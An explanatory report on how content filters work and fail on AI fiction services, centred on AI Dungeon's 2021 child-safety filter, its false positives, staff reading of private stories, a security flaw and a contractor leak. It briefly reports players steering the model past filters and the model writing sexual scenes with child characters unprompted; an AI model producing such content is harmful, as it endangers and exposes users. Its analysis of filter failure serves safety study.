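# Content filters on AI fiction services and how they fail

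## How fiction services work and where their filters sit

On a fiction service, a person and a language model take turns writing a story or playing roles. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Examples of fiction services include AI Dungeon, from the company Latitude, and Character.AI, where users chat with invented or borrowed characters. Many people do the same thing with a general chatbot. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. Over a third involved fiction, including original stories, role-play, fan fiction (new stories about existing characters) and erotica. Heavy users produced a large part of the fiction.

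The operator of an AI fiction service sets rules for what the model may write and relies mostly on filters to enforce them. Filters are automatic checks that block, replace or flag text going to or from the model. Fiction produces many false positives, where a filter stops permitted text, and many false negatives, where it lets forbidden text through.

### The path of one turn

Suppose a user has spent an evening on a story about Ines, a smuggler looking for her brother Tomas. The user types that Ines puts a knife to the harbour guard's throat and asks where the ship went. The service returns a paragraph in which the guard swallows, a line of blood runs into his collar, and he tells her it sailed north at noon. The user can then continue the story, ask for a different paragraph, or write her own in its place. The University of Saskatchewan's *How To Use AI Dungeon To Create Interactive Stories*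 recommends the last two options to beginners.

A fiction service may involve two companies. The model provider trains the language model and sets conditions on its use, and the deployer builds the service on the model and runs it for the public. One company can do both jobs, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Where the jobs are separate, the provider mostly reaches users through the deployer. OpenAI explains in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that when a developer's users try to generate sexual material involving children, it notifies the developer and gives it the chance to ban them. A developer that lets a persistent pattern continue loses access itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises deployers in *API Safeguards Tools* to attach a scrambled ID to each user that does not reveal who the person is, and to warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders.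 At the most thorough level, it advises them to run their own human review.

The model keeps no record of the story, so the deployer has to send it everything relevant each time, not only the new sentence about the knife. This text is called the context. Latitude lists the contents of AI Dungeon's context in *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?*: standing instructions, plot essentials, notes on characters, a summary of the story, retrieved memories, recent history, and, close to the end, the user's latest action. The model writes a continuation of the context, which the deployer shows to the user, stores, and includes in the history for the next turn.

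The context has a maximum size, and a long story outgrows it. In AI Dungeon, the instructions, summary and other required parts can take up to 70% of the space. About half of the rest goes to history, a quarter to character notes and a quarter to retrieved memories. If the required parts use 3,200 tokens of an 8,000-token context (a token is a word or a piece of one), history gets about 2,400. If an action and its reply total 150 tokens, that is enough for about sixteen exchanges, and everything older drops out unless the summary or a retrieved memory preserves it.

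Character notes only partly solve this problem. According to AI Dungeon's *All About Story Cards*, a note enters the context when one of its trigger words appears in recent text, which in the example above would cover the last twelve actions. If the trigger for Tomas's note is his name and the story has lately called him "her brother", the note and the age it gives are left out of the context.

### Where a filter can act

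A deployer can check the user's text before the model receives it. The crudest check is a blocklist, a list of forbidden words; an allowlist permits only the words on it. Large services now rely more on classifiers, trained programs that score a text for categories such as sexual content. OpenAI's moderation guide for developers describes a free classifier that returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

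The deployer picks a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a documentation page for software that adds moderation checks to a model, includes a sample rule that stops the conversation when the violence score passes 0.5. An example image in OpenAI's guide, a single frame from a war film, scores above 0.8, so that rule would stop a conversation containing it.

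The same classifier can check the model's reply. Many services display a reply word by word as the model produces it, but OpenAI's scores arrive only once the whole reply exists. The deployer can either hold the text back or risk withdrawing a paragraph that the user has half read. AI Dungeon partly avoids this problem by having the model write several replies to each action, so that if one fails the filter, the player receives another (*How does content moderation work?*). If a filter wrongly rejected one reply in a hundred at random, three replies would all fail about once in a million turns. In practice, they will all fail much more often than that, because all three describe the same events, such as a knife attack.

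A provider can also train the model itself to decline restricted requests. The model then writes an apology in place of the next paragraph, and no separate program blocks anything. AI Dungeon's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* explains that a pop-up message comes from Latitude's filter, while an apology inside the story comes from the model's training, which Latitude did not do. Training can also soften a response without producing a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a method it calls safe completions may lead the model to give a partial or high-level answer. In a story, that could mean a scene that cuts away before showing the wound.

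*Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a hybrid of these approaches. Classifiers run alongside a conversation, and when one fires, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's context to steer its reply. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply entirely. A user whose story has been steered may notice only that a character has become unexpectedly reasonable.

Finally, a company can check stored text later, which lets it look for patterns across many messages. OpenAI notes in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that a message may look harmless alone but concerning as part of a long conversation or of several conversations. These checks come too late to change the story, but they can affect what happens to the account. They also require the company to keep readable copies of what people wrote.

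### What can follow a flag

The mildest responses to flagged text are to try again without telling the user, or to refuse and display a message. Stronger responses are warnings and closer scrutiny. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, then relax them after a period with few or no violations. Those users will presumably get more false positives in the meantime.

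In human review, staff or contractors read the text. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at the flagged passage with the surrounding conversation, then dismiss it, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversed bans. The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they are weak evidence about stories. The reversals don't measure wrongful bans, because about 97% of the banned accounts never appealed.

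The most serious outcome is a report to an outside body. US companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the country's clearing house for such reports. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic sent 15,079. More than four-fifths of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploads against databases of known material, which doesn't apply to newly written stories. OpenAI bans accounts for written fiction that sexualises minors, and also files a report when apparent abuse material is involved.

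Reviewers refer cases to the police when they find an imminent and credible risk to other people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figure of over 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, which came without a breakdown. OpenAI lists fictional talk of violence among the things its systems must distinguish from real threats.

### Why fiction is hard to classify

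The same words can often either endorse something or depict it. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and automatic systems are unreliable at this even on short, plain texts. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) tested language models on posts that quote hateful or false claims to rebut them. The models misclassified the quotation as the writer's own view in 20% of the rebuttals of hate speech and 23% of the rebuttals of misinformation. GPT-4's error rate in the later moderation step was 15.8% where it had confused use with mention and 4.5% where it had not.

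Filters also pass abusive text as harmless. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) compared misogynist sentences in mixed Hindi and English with sentences that condemn the same slur. It masked the slur, so classifiers had only the surrounding words to go on. The best of several simple classifiers correctly cleared all 72 condemnations but also cleared 14 of the 72 abusive sentences. Fiction should be harder to classify than the sentences in these tests, because a villain can use a slur sincerely with no disapproval nearby, and the author's condemnation may not come until he loses, chapters later.

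Some classifiers do not make the distinction. In OpenAI's guide, the category "hate" covers content that expresses, incites or promotes hatred, while "violence" includes content that only depicts death or injury. By that definition, flagging the blood on the guard's collar is correct, and it becomes a false positive only if the deployer permits violent stories but blocks flagged text anyway. Other errors come from over-sensitivity to a word. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) lists the request "make a sexy novel" as a false positive because it is broad and contains no instructions for doing anything harmful.

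Enforcing a rule about minors may depend on an age the user typed forty turns ago, in text that has since left the context. A classifier that scores one message at a time has no access to that earlier message at all. A character's age can also be ambiguous. One user in the conversations that Gupta and colleagues studied kept revising a time-travel story in which a news editor from Los Angeles goes back to the 1990s, becomes a teenage schoolgirl, and by the end has feelings for the man who travelled with her. Nothing sexual happens, but a filter for romance involving a minor would need her age, and the story gives her both the editor's and the schoolgirl's.

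Companies have begun to use earlier context when judging later messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs, for use when a later message would look innocent without them. In OpenAI's tests of difficult long conversations, its updates raised the rate of safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. This work concerns people in distress. Fiction poses a different problem because warning signs are a normal part of the plot.

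The last difficulty is that the user and the model both write the story. If the user brings a knife into a scene, the model may describe the blood. If that description breaks a rule, a service that penalises the user is punishing her for a sentence she did not write, though she may well have steered towards it. The sentence also stays in the history, so a check on the next turn's context can flag it again even if her next action is mild. Long stories can also make the model itself less restrained. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can degrade over long interactions, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reported, though two months later the company estimated that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of hard long conversations.

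### Rare violations and false alarms

Even a very good classifier's flags are mostly wrong when the base rate, the share of text that breaks the rule, is very low. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 turns break the rule, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 95 turns and wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900, so under 1% of its flags are right.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

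| Classifier and base rate | Caught | Missed | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%; 100 violations | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1%; 100 violations | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1%; 100 violations | 60 | 40 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%; 80,000 violations | 76,000 | 4,000 | 9,200 | 89% |

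The bottom row assumes that 8% of user queries are malicious, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of safety monitors, gives as a realistic share. At that rate the original classifier looks excellent. But a base rate of 100 in a million is also plausible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages, the same rate, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The base rate for a forbidden kind of story will vary with the service and the rule, and a deployer can't learn it without reading a sample of stories.

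The assumed error rates are also optimistic. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured Llama Guard, Meta's family of moderation models. On one set of user prompts, the original version wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless prompts and missed 53% of the harmful ones. On the same set, the third version wrongly flagged 5% and missed 50%.

For the user, what counts is the chance of getting through an evening undisturbed. If each turn has a false-positive rate $f$ and errors are independent, the chance that a story of $n$ turns meets at least one false alarm is

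$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f = 1\%$ and 50 turns, this comes to about 39%. If the service checks the action and the reply separately, at 1% each, the 100 checks raise it to about 63%. With one check per turn at a rate of 0.1%, it falls to about 5%.

The formula's weak assumption is that false alarms are independent from turn to turn. Whatever triggers the filter, perhaps a character's name or a setting such as a brothel or a battlefield, tends to recur on the next turn. So fewer stories will have a false alarm than the formula predicts, but those that do will have many. Gupta and colleagues found people who repeatedly request variations of the same story, sometimes for months, and such a person could run into the same mistaken block every night.

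Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, because every text that scores between the old threshold and the new one now passes, forbidden or not. Getting the results in the second row of the table therefore requires building a better classifier. The third row is closer to what happens when a deployer only moves the threshold. Its 60% is an invented figure, but real ones can be worse. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a specially trained safety classifier caught just 40% of the unsafe texts when its false-positive rate was held to 1%. Letting the classifier reason step by step before answering cut that to 13.8%, even though such reasoning improved overall accuracy.

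Keeping the threshold low and having people sort the flags is poorly suited to fiction services. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) recommends this approach for detecting malicious commands on computer networks, arguing that missing an attack is worse than using more of an analyst's time. On a fiction service, however, each false flag sends a reviewer a story by someone who broke no rule, and in the example there are 9,999 of them for every 95 real violations. Reviewers are also few. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages among millions.

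### Private and published text

Filters apply differently to a story that other people can read. AI Dungeon's *What is Private, Unlisted, and Published Content?* describes three settings. Private stories, the default, are open only to their author, unlisted stories are open to anyone with the link, and published stories are open to everyone and must follow the community's rules. Before publication, an automatic check rates a scenario (the starting point of a story that others can play) as Everyone, Teen, Mature or Unrated, and an author who disagrees can ask for a human review.

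Readers can report published stories that they think break the rules. The share of real violations among reported stories is likely to be far above the base rate of one in 10,000, and a moderator who opens one is reading what its author chose to show to strangers. Private text has no reader except its author, so a company will rarely learn of a violation without automatic scanning. Violations in the scanned text are only as common as the base rate, and people wrote that text believing nobody else would see it.

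A company can limit the consequences of scanning stories. Latitude encrypts private stories in storage but has to decrypt them for the model, which cannot process encrypted text. A filter against sexual content involving minors also runs at that stage. It blocks the reply but takes no action against the player. Latitude says its staff read a private story only if the player gives permission or submits it as feedback. If the filter blocks a reply by mistake, the player can press a button to continue, which also sends the story for review without a name attached.

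## AI Dungeon in 2021: a rushed filter and the reading of private stories

From late April to August 2021, Latitude staff read private text that an automatic filter had flagged, and the company banned some players over what the filter found. The filter targeted sexual content involving children. Players complained that it kept stopping innocent stories and that strangers were reading what they had written in private. Few of them defended the content it targeted.

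### Sixteen months with few limits

Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019 on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download. A hundred thousand people played in the first week, according to Utah Business, and six weeks later the game had over a million players.

Sexual content was a problem from the start. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that within days of the launch, Walton told players on Reddit that several of them had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable". In the game's first months, players also posted warnings that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode, which discarded the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. Some players found that the mode improved the erotic writing, because the suggestions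 that passed the filter relied more on analogy and euphemism.

In July 2020 Latitude moved to GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI offered only as a paid online service. OpenAI required most customers to run its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude. OpenAI was also using AI Dungeon in its marketing as an example of what the model could do. That year Latitude tried one crude filter of its own, which replaced every instance of the word "rape" with "respect", and then dropped it.

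Walton told Utah Business in February 2021 that limiting content was difficult because a language model starts with everything possible and the developer has to add the limits, unlike an ordinary game, where nothing can happen until a programmer writes it. The magazine's reporter turned off safe mode on a first try, playing a princess out to rescue her kingdom, and the story quickly became graphic. Walton said Latitude wanted to give players ways to avoid content they didn't want and did not intend to police their stories.

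### The filter of 26 April

OpenAI ran GPT-3, so it received the text of each turn. OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system showed that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual encounters involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately.

Latitude switched on a filter on Monday 26 April without telling players or its community moderators. Players saw only an error message, "The AI doesn't know what to say", and spent the day guessing at the reason. Latitude explained the change on Tuesday in a blog post that began, according to ActuIA, "Yesterday, we released a test system". The ban covered sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy characters who only appear to be minors. Violence, profanity and sex between consenting adults would still be allowed. Latitude also promised a better feedback system, a way to report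 false positives, and advance notice to moderators, according to Analytics India Magazine's *When AI Turns Rogue*.

The post gave few details about how the filter worked. It called the filter an automated system and referred to content "flagged by the model", which suggests a trained classifier. But Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the first version as a blocklist and mentions keyword searches through private text. The errors players reported look much more like the result of word matching.

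The best-known false positive is a sentence that TechSpot gives as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". A program that looks for a child's age close to a sexual expression would match "8-year-old" and "turn on", because it cannot tell that the age is a laptop's. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, a player called Kagamirin02 describes playing a mother whose children the model could no longer mention, and who could not hug them goodbye before leaving for work. The same kind of rule would flag "hug" beside "kids".

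Other cases are harder to explain. One Reddit user got a flag for "Did you find that stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy?", which contains a word for a child but nothing sexual. Either that word was enough to trigger the filter, or the filter also used earlier lines of the story. Kagamirin02 posted a screenshot of another story, about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, that was flagged right after the word "fuck". The filter probably misclassified the swearing as sexual content. These explanations are guesses from the outside, but Walton confirmed to Vice that the flags on Kagamirin02's stories were errors.

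The mother's case was probably the most damaging kind for a storyteller, because a character's children, unlike a laptop, keep appearing in the story and triggering the block.

The filter also let through text it should have caught. Vice found screenshots of such misses on the game's subreddit among the complaints about false flags, and one angry player told Latitude on Twitter that the AI was still writing sexual material about children. Safe mode had already shown the weakness of word lists, which can miss a scene that is clear to a reader but contains none of the listed words.

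Nobody published an error rate, so we don't know how often the filter failed in either direction. The screenshots came from annoyed players, who had no reason to post the turns that went through normally. Screen Rant (2021) looked at the game after the change and judged that the safeguards mostly worked and that false flags seemed to be the exception. But Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, an apology written after the company had changed its main AI provider, concedes that false positives made it hard to create stories even for players who understood the rule. I would give the apology more weight than one reviewer's tests, since Latitude could see the flags. Both may be right, though, because a filter that errs on a tiny share of turns can still interrupt many stories.

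### Who read the flagged stories

Latitude's blog post said that the company reviewed flagged content to improve its detection model, enforce its policies and comply with the law. Players wanted to know whether this included stories they had never shared, and it did. Latitude explained the procedure on Discord, the chat service where much of the community gathered. If a passage seemed to have been flagged by mistake, the moderator would stop reading. If the flag seemed right, Vice reports, moderators "may look at the user's other stories" for signs of prohibited use.

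One staff member's judgement of a single passage could therefore expose everything an account had written to review. Walton played down the scale, saying that people looked only in the "very few cases" where a story broke the terms of service, and that the reader was a Latitude developer who checked that the automated system was accurate. These two statements conflict, because a developer checking the system's accuracy also has to read wrongly flagged passages from players who broke no rule.

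The volume of play also makes "very few" hard to believe, unless the filter was much better than players thought. Stories begun over four days in mid-April contained about 12 million actions by players and the model. If the filter wrongly flagged one action in a thousand, it would have raised about 3,000 false flags a day. Latitude had 20 employees, who presumably read only a small part of what the filter caught.

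### The argument over private text

The players who spoke to reporters mostly accepted that Latitude had to moderate stories that other people could see, but they objected to its moderation of private ones. One player, Mimi, told Wired that the community felt betrayed that the company would scan and read private fiction. Mimi claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, including poetry, *Twilight Zone* parodies and erotica.

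Some players had more at stake than embarrassment. A married man told Vice that he used the game to explore BDSM because his wife did not want to and he would not consider being unfaithful to her. Another player, CabbieCat, used it to deal with experiences of child sexual assault, and valued being able to pause or edit a scene. The filter was bound to be especially hard on survivors, because a story about their abuse may contain the combination that the filter looked for, and a reviewer who judged the flag correct could then read their other stories. CabbieCat compared the discovery to finding a "hidden camera in the bedroom".

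On the day the filter appeared, a player wrote on Discord that nearly everyone could accept a ban on underage content, but that it was hard to invest in a product whose enforcement might expand arbitrarily. Another asked on Twitter how the filter would protect any real person.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement to Wired, "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one." On this view, a company should not supply a machine that writes such things on request, whether or not anyone else reads the story. Latitude agreed with the rule. It declared "zero tolerance", and its staff had previously banned players they learned were producing this material.

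Checking the model's output also protects players from sexual content they didn't ask for, whatever one thinks about the privacy of fiction. Screen Rant reports that before the filter, ordinary scenes with child characters sometimes turned sexual without any prompting from the player. Someone playing a schoolteacher or a parent might have come across such a passage.

But this argument supports blocking the paragraph, not having a person read the story afterwards. Human review was meant to correct the filter and find people who sought out such scenes on purpose. Latitude could have corrected the filter using flags that players chose to send in. Finding deliberate users does require someone to look at private text, or a program trusted to ban people unaided. The disagreement was therefore over whether a written scene with no real victim justifies either, which Altman's statement doesn't address.

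The philosophy paper *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites AI Dungeon in discussing the norms that suit creative conversation with a machine, which it says include originality and the freedom to surprise. It argues that the demand for civil speech does not easily apply to a private exchange with a creative prompter, but accepts that blocking toxic content such as racist comments may often still be necessary.

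### The security flaw and what it revealed

While Latitude was preparing its filter, it was also fixing a serious security flaw. On 18 April a security researcher using the name AetherDevSecOps found that outsiders could read unpublished stories in bulk, at about a thousand requests a minute. The researcher told Latitude the next day. Symmetrical Data Security's *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021) reproduces the full report, which followed on 28 April, two days after the filter went live. The site held roughly 50 million stories, and those going back to 16 December 2019 had been at risk.

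AetherDevSecOps had reported the same flaw once before. Latitude had fixed it, but it came back, so the researcher decided to tell the players as well this time. In *2021 API Vulnerability*, Latitude says that it repaired the flaw promptly, that to its knowledge only the researcher had used it, and that it took too long to disclose the incident.

Before deleting the stories, AetherDevSecOps counted what was in them. The download contained about 343,000 adventures, created from 15 April up to the start of 19 April. The researcher dropped multiplayer games, copied adventures, opening scenarios and everything the model had written, and kept no more than five adventures per user. That left 188,000 adventures with 3.9 million actions typed by players.

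The classification was simple word matching. An adventure counted as explicit if the player had typed a word that is only ever sexual. A word that is sometimes sexual marked it only as not safe for work. By this measure, 31.4% of the adventures were explicit and 46.3% were not safe for work, including the explicit ones.

AetherDevSecOps called both percentages lower bounds because the word lists were incomplete. That is reasonable for the first figure, which also leaves out stories where only the model wrote anything explicit. I'm less convinced about the second, because one ambiguous word anywhere in a long adventure was enough to mark the whole of it. Ignoring context, the flaw that spoiled Latitude's filter, could have inflated this figure. The report also equates almost half of the adventures with almost half of the "userbase", which doesn't follow, since a prolific player could supply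 five adventures to the sample.

Still, sexual fiction was clearly one of the main things people did with the game. The researcher didn't count how many stories involved children, and Latitude declined to give Wired figures even for sexual content in general, so there is no public estimate of how common the forbidden material was.

The report changed the privacy argument by showing how sensitive the stored text was. AetherDevSecOps wrote that anyone who obtained it would have something like the records of an adult website, with the same potential for blackmail. Given this risk, the researcher called Latitude's plan to have staff read flagged stories "a tremendous misstep".

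As part of the repair, Latitude disabled several site functions that shared the flaw, including the one that handled typed feedback. Feedback typed on the site therefore went undelivered in the same week that Latitude asked players to report the filter's mistakes, apparently with no clear sign to the sender.

### Bans for sentences the model wrote

The first version of the system could ban accounts automatically. Latitude later admitted that it had banned some players by mistake, and that others had lost their accounts over content they hadn't written.

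The model's training was part of the cause. Latitude had fine-tuned a general model, training it further on a smaller collection of texts so that it would write like an adventure game. For the 2019 version, this collection included about 30 megabytes of stories from a website where amateurs post branching fiction. Players found unsafe material in the fine-tuning data, and Latitude admits that it should have screened the data better. It removed the material and trained a new model, but then concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe data, which Latitude could not remove.

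AI Dungeon sent the story so far back to the model on every turn, so the filter could count a line the model had written as the player's offence. An anonymous commenter under Techdirt's case study describes an automatic ban that followed when the player sent the model's own text back for the next turn. This is a single unverified comment, but it fits the way the game worked.

Players could delete a line before continuing, so leaving it in was sometimes a choice. OpenAI also found that some players typed words that led the game to produce prohibited scenes. TechSpot put more of the blame on the model but accepted that some people had sought such scenes. No company published what share of players had sought them, so outsiders can infer little about a player from a ban.

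*The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) argues that users took all the blame for text they had written together with Latitude's system. It adds that it was unclear how anyone could audit the system, since Latitude had not developed the underlying model. The paper recommends a clear chain of responsibility and tools that let players limit unwanted content themselves. The point about auditing applies to OpenAI's model, but it does not excuse Latitude's own decisions. Latitude chose the fine-tuning stories and let a program ban people without first checking who had written the offending line.

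### Ratings and departures

Players first showed their anger in the app stores. AI Dungeon's Google Play rating had once been as high as 4.8, but it had fallen to 2.6 and was still dropping when Utah Business wrote about the game three weeks after the filter. Players were deliberately lowering the rating, so it reflects their anger more than the game's quality. Twitter and Reddit filled with memes and claims of cancelled subscriptions. The argument on the unofficial Discord server moved so fast that the moderators effectively closed the server so they could sleep.

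Walton and a spokesperson answered reporters, but Utah Business found that the company had done nothing in those three weeks to address the community's concerns. Some players were already leaving. The new Discord server of NovelAI, a rival built on an openly available model outside OpenAI's control, gained over 6,000 members within days, before the service had reached its first test version.

### The contractor leak

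On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted around 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to Taskup, a company that worked for OpenAI's data-labelling vendor. Latitude had never used Taskup. A Taskup contractor was labelling examples to help OpenAI detect sexual text involving children. By Latitude's account, some of the examples came from AI Dungeon, and OpenAI had shared them without Latitude's knowledge or permission.

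This was technically unrelated to the security flaw, though players often confuse the two. The researcher in April got in through a hole in Latitude's site and, by every account, released only anonymous counts. The contractor in May received the text as part of the job and published it.

The leak was close to what the objectors had feared, but it came from a company they had not been thinking about. The rules Latitude had explained on Discord concerned its own moderators, so they did not protect players from a reader three companies away, at a firm Latitude hadn't heard of. The contractor also claimed to hold details that could identify one player. Latitude thinks the player may have typed real names and places into an adventure. Nobody ever published those details.

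Latitude did not tell its players at once, and has since called the delay a mistake. Its lawyers had advised it to wait until it had reported the incident to every authority responsible under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. OpenAI also had to approve all communications at the time, which took longer than Latitude would have liked. OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the vendor.

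### The August settlement

By the summer, OpenAI's own filter was blocking players, and it was stricter than Latitude's rules. In mid-August 2021, Latitude announced a compromise, which Techdirt quotes. When a player's text set off OpenAI's filter, the game would no longer stop. Latitude's own model would write the next paragraph instead.

This made the strict filter much less important. A violent or erotic scene between adults might still trigger it, but a flag now only determined which model continued the story. Latitude's narrower ban applied either way. The company expected fewer wrong flags and warned that rerouted turns would be slower.

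The player probably got lower-quality text as well. An undated later roadmap from Latitude lists a new version of its Griffin model built on GPT-J, an openly released model far smaller than GPT-3. Latitude did not say there whether this was the model that took over flagged requests, but a small company could run a model of about that size itself. If it was, a player might have noticed the prose getting worse just as a scene became intense.

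The settlement improved play more than privacy. OpenAI's filter still had to score the text before anyone could reroute it, so players' words presumably still went to OpenAI. Latitude itself stopped reading players' stories when it ended manual moderation the same month. It later wrote that it agreed with the players who had called the practice an invasion of privacy.

### Who found the problem, and what choice Latitude had

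In the spring of 2021, most of the public account came from OpenAI, which said that its monitoring had found the stories and that it had told Latitude to act. Latitude's spokesperson told Wired that the company was working on "necessary changes" following the warning, and did not offer a different version.

In its later apology, Latitude reverses the order. It says it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children, and then raised the matter with OpenAI itself. The two accounts are partly compatible. Latitude could easily see what players published, while OpenAI's monitoring covered text passing through its model, including private stories. Latitude may therefore have raised the problem with published stories, and OpenAI the problem with private ones.

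Neither account explains why the filter took until 2021. Both companies had plenty of time to build one carefully, since players had been posting warnings from the first months of the game and Latitude had already banned people for this.

The apology also says that OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit this material. If so, the change explains why there was a deadline but not why the material was banned. Latitude's April post had said that the content broke Latitude's own policies, and Utah Business understood that it already violated OpenAI's terms.

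The apology says that Latitude could either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which would have excluded the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. "The risk of getting shut down was real," it adds. Evidence from the time partly supports this. OpenAI was Latitude's only supplier of language models, and in early May an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology. Latitude seems to have built its own filter in April and ended up with OpenAI's as well.

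Latitude's April statements and its apology differ most on why people read flagged stories. In April Latitude gave its own reasons, and Walton defended the practice as a check on accuracy. The apology says that OpenAI required it. The only evidence for this is Latitude's word, written after it had changed its main provider and while it was trying to win players back. But if OpenAI was already vetting Latitude's public statements in April, as it was by the time of the leak, that would explain why Latitude didn't mention the requirement.

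Even by Latitude's account, the deadline explains the bad filter better than it explains the company's silence on the first day or the program that banned people automatically. Latitude accepts some of this criticism in its apology, where it calls the filter "poorly executed", admits that it failed to explain what was going on, and says it has since parted ways with employees and consultants whose advice it regrets.

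When AI Dungeon went on sale on Steam, a large online games store, in the summer of 2022, players complained about the $30 price and again brought up the reading of private stories, according to TechRaptor's *AI Dungeon Steam Release Prompts Community Backlash* (2022). Latitude replied that it no longer read them, and that people who learned "what really went down" with OpenAI responded with "surprise and empathy".

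## Later designs: AI Dungeon, NovelAI, Zeta and Atelier Ryza

Latitude replaced its 2021 rules with the "Walls Approach", described in a 2022 blog post. A filter still stops the model at a fixed limit, but players who reach it aren't penalized. NovelAI, a rival that grew out of the same dispute, encrypts stories so that its own staff can't read them. Zeta, an interactive story service, faced complaints about its moderation in late 2026. The makers of a chatbot game based on the Atelier Ryza series have announced limits on what players can type, to protect the heroine's reputation.

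### One forbidden category

In a private single-player story, Latitude forbids the model only one kind of content, which AI Dungeon's moderation rules describe as content that "promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children". Latitude's *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines* add content that suggests such exploitation. In 2023 the filter apparently covered much more. Latitude's *What’s the difference between Published, Unlisted, and Private Visibility?* described a filter that checked private stories for anything that might break the rules for published ones.

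The narrow wording matters for players like CabbieCat, who used the game to work through experiences of childhood abuse. The rule as written allows stories that depict abuse without approving of it, but the filter may still block them because classifiers are bad at telling depiction from approval.

For everything else, the player sets the limit. AI Dungeon's old safe mode disappointed its users because they still ran into uncomfortable scenes with it switched on. In *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon*, Latitude admits that judging generated text is a hard problem and "one we haven't done well on in the past". It now sends the model's replies to Hive, an outside company that sells classifiers, which returns a safety score. The player's setting determines which scores are acceptable. Latitude compares the three settings to film ratings, with Safe roughly PG, Moderate close to PG-13, and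 Mature R.

New accounts start on Safe, according to Latitude's *Understanding AI Dungeon System Settings*, and players must confirm that they are 18 or older to choose Mature. Someone who starts the story of Ines the smuggler without changing the settings may therefore find that the harbour guard starts talking before the knife draws blood. The Safe setting is meant to keep violence out, so this is not a false positive, and the player can change the setting. Players now mostly choose the threshold themselves, whereas in 2021 Latitude set it for everyone.

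The drawback is that private text goes to one more company, Hive. Latitude says Hive deletes the text immediately, never looks at it and doesn't train on it. Players can't check this, and the 2021 contractor leak gives them some reason to care about such promises.

Latitude has also dropped a feature that let players ban words themselves. It blames "token conversion" and says many newer models don't support logit bias, which adjusts a model's odds of choosing a particular token. A single word may correspond to several tokens, or to different ones depending on its spelling and the spaces around it, so lowering the odds of one can leave the others available. Latitude now recommends that players instruct the model on what to avoid.

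### Several replies to one action

Latitude doesn't give the number of replies that AI Dungeon's model writes to each action. Suppose it is three, and suppose the filter wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable replies. With a single reply, the player would meet a mistaken block on one turn in twenty, and an evening of 50 turns would have about a 92% chance of at least one. If the three replies fail independently, all three fail with probability

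$$0.05^3 = 0.000125,$$

or once in 8,000 turns. The chance of a mistaken block during the evening falls to about 0.6%.

But the three replies all continue the same story. In Kagamirin02's 2021 story, three replies to the mother's goodbye would all mention her children, and most would probably include a hug, so a filter that reacts to the combination would reject most or all of them. The replies also come from the same model, which may turn a scene sexual in all three attempts if it has learned from unsafe text, as Latitude found in 2021 that its own model had. And if a filter scores recent history along with the new reply, one old line counts against every candidate.

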